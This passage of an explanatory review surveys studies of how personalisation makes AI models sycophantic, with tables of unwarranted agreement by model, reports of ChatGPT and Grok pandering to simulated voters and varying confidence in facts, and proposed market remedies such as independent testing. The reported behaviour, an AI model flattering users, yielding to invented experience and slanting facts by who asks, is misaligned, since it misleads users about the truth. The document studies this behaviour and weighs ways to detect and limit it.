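Assistants adapt to users, but by very different amounts. The table shows fuller results from the test in which Jain and colleagues gave models requests for advice from people who were in the wrong. It lists how often each model failed to suggest that the person was at fault in any way, and how that rate changed when the model also received two weeks of a student's conversations or a short memory profile distilled from them.

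| Model | Without context | With conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

In three models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it was drawn from. One difference is that the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than what the model knows about the user.

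In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models invented user profiles without any such instruction. A language model then compared each personalised answer with a generic one. If profiles made no difference, it would judge the personalised answer to show more of any given quality half the time.

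| Task and quality compared | Personalised answer showed more |
|---|---|
| Personal advice: emotional validation | 65.8% |
| Personal advice: accepts the user's framing | 26.8% |
| Moral judgement: emotional validation | 63.8% |
| Moral judgement: accepts the user's framing | 50.9% |
| Debate: openness to the user's opinion | 70.4% |

When giving personal advice, the models became warmer but also questioned the user's account of the problem more often. When they made moral judgements about the same kind of forum posts that Jain and colleagues used, profiles did not change how they assigned blame. The missing instruction may explain why the two experiments had different results. The profiles also differed, since Kelley and Riedl combined random traits such as age and personality, which are weak evidence of what the user believes.

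In debates, the models became more open to the user's position. Neutral text unrelated to the user did not have this effect on the one model tested with it. In a ten-round debate, also with one model, a profile alone did not make the model abandon its position more often than generic objections did. When the simulated user argued from personal experience that fitted the profile, the odds that the model had switched sides were about 2.4 times as high. Switching may be partly reasonable, because personal experience can be evidence, but these experiences were invented and often concerned public policy.

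In their test of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues also separated the effect of knowledge about the user from the effect of conversation length. The long conversations in the table had about 32,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process.

| What came before the message | Change in unwarranted agreement |
|---|---|
| A profile of the supposed author | +6.97 points |
| The profile, then a long conversation with the same person | +3.53 points |
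| The profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 points |
| A long personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| A long technical conversation, no profile | −1.45 points |

The profile raised unwarranted agreement by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus, the smallest increase, and by 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, the largest. A company can therefore offer personalisation with almost no increase in unwarranted agreement, at least on these messages. Personal conversations from a different person also raised agreement, so some of the effect must come from the personal tone rather than from knowledge of the user's beliefs.

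Political questions are the closest match to the newspaper models in which readers are divided. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had a language model play five kinds of American voter, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left. The simulated voters discussed immigration, elections and vaccines with ChatGPT and Grok without stating their ideology. *AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots moved towards the voter's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. Depending on the voter, they also recommended different news sources and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts.

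The varying confidence is the clearest sign of slant, since the evidence for a fact does not depend on who asks. The rate of movement is harder to interpret because the researchers told the simulated voters to persuade the chatbot, and to stop when they had succeeded or given up. Real users may argue less. Still, both companies' chatbots adapted to voters on both sides, which looks more like personalisation than like two newspapers each choosing a side.

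### Market remedies

Independent published tests have the most evidence behind them. The experiments above show that testers can detect slant and that models differ enough for the results to be useful to buyers, but not that buyers act on them or that companies improve because of them. Results also depend on the choice of test, since two earlier benchmarks gave Gemini opposite rankings.

Tests of personalised assistants should include the personalisation. A tester can ask the same question as several users with different beliefs and compare the answers, as Bisbee and colleagues did. This recreates the shared report that personalisation removes. It can also reveal slant when nobody knows the right answer, because at least one of two conflicting answers must be wrong. In Egorov and Sonin's model, a tester can work out how strongly the AI responds to the facts by varying a user's preferences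 and beliefs separately.

The case for showing users side-by-side answers from rival companies rests mainly on theory. Comparison could expose errors, and a judge like the one in Hörner and Onuchic's model could even use it to make assistants honest. But in an experiment by Alysandratos and colleagues, people did worse than chance at picking the expert. A comparison service would probably do better to point out where the answers conflict than to ask the user to pick a favourite. It should also withhold the user's profile from the assistants, so that they don't all lean towards her beliefs.

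Buyers who bear the cost of errors, such as firms, have a stronger reason to want accuracy and are better able to measure it. A restaurant chain could ask two assistants about 200 past decisions whose outcomes it knows but the assistants do not. If one were right 75 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, the difference would be more than three times its standard error, the amount by which chance alone would typically shift it. An owner with one restaurant would probably have too few past decisions to detect the difference.

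This argument also rests on theory, and a firm's interests may differ from those of the manager who chooses the assistant. The manager may enjoy agreement or want analysis that supports a plan she has already proposed. High stakes do not seem to make the models more careful. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, a profile raised unwarranted agreement by 6.99 points at high stakes and by 6.94 at medium stakes. The firm would have to impose discipline by checking results.

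Companies could also limit personalisation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving profiles out when a question calls for factual correction. Fortune (2025) reported on an MIT study of 16 million chatbot answers about elections, which found that models can be sensitive to steering. Cen, a researcher quoted in the article, similarly suggested that an assistant start with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation shape what follows. Users would lose some useful tailoring at first, since Kelley and Riedl found more pushback against users' framing when models had a profile. But everyone who asked the same question would first get much the same answer, which outsiders could check.
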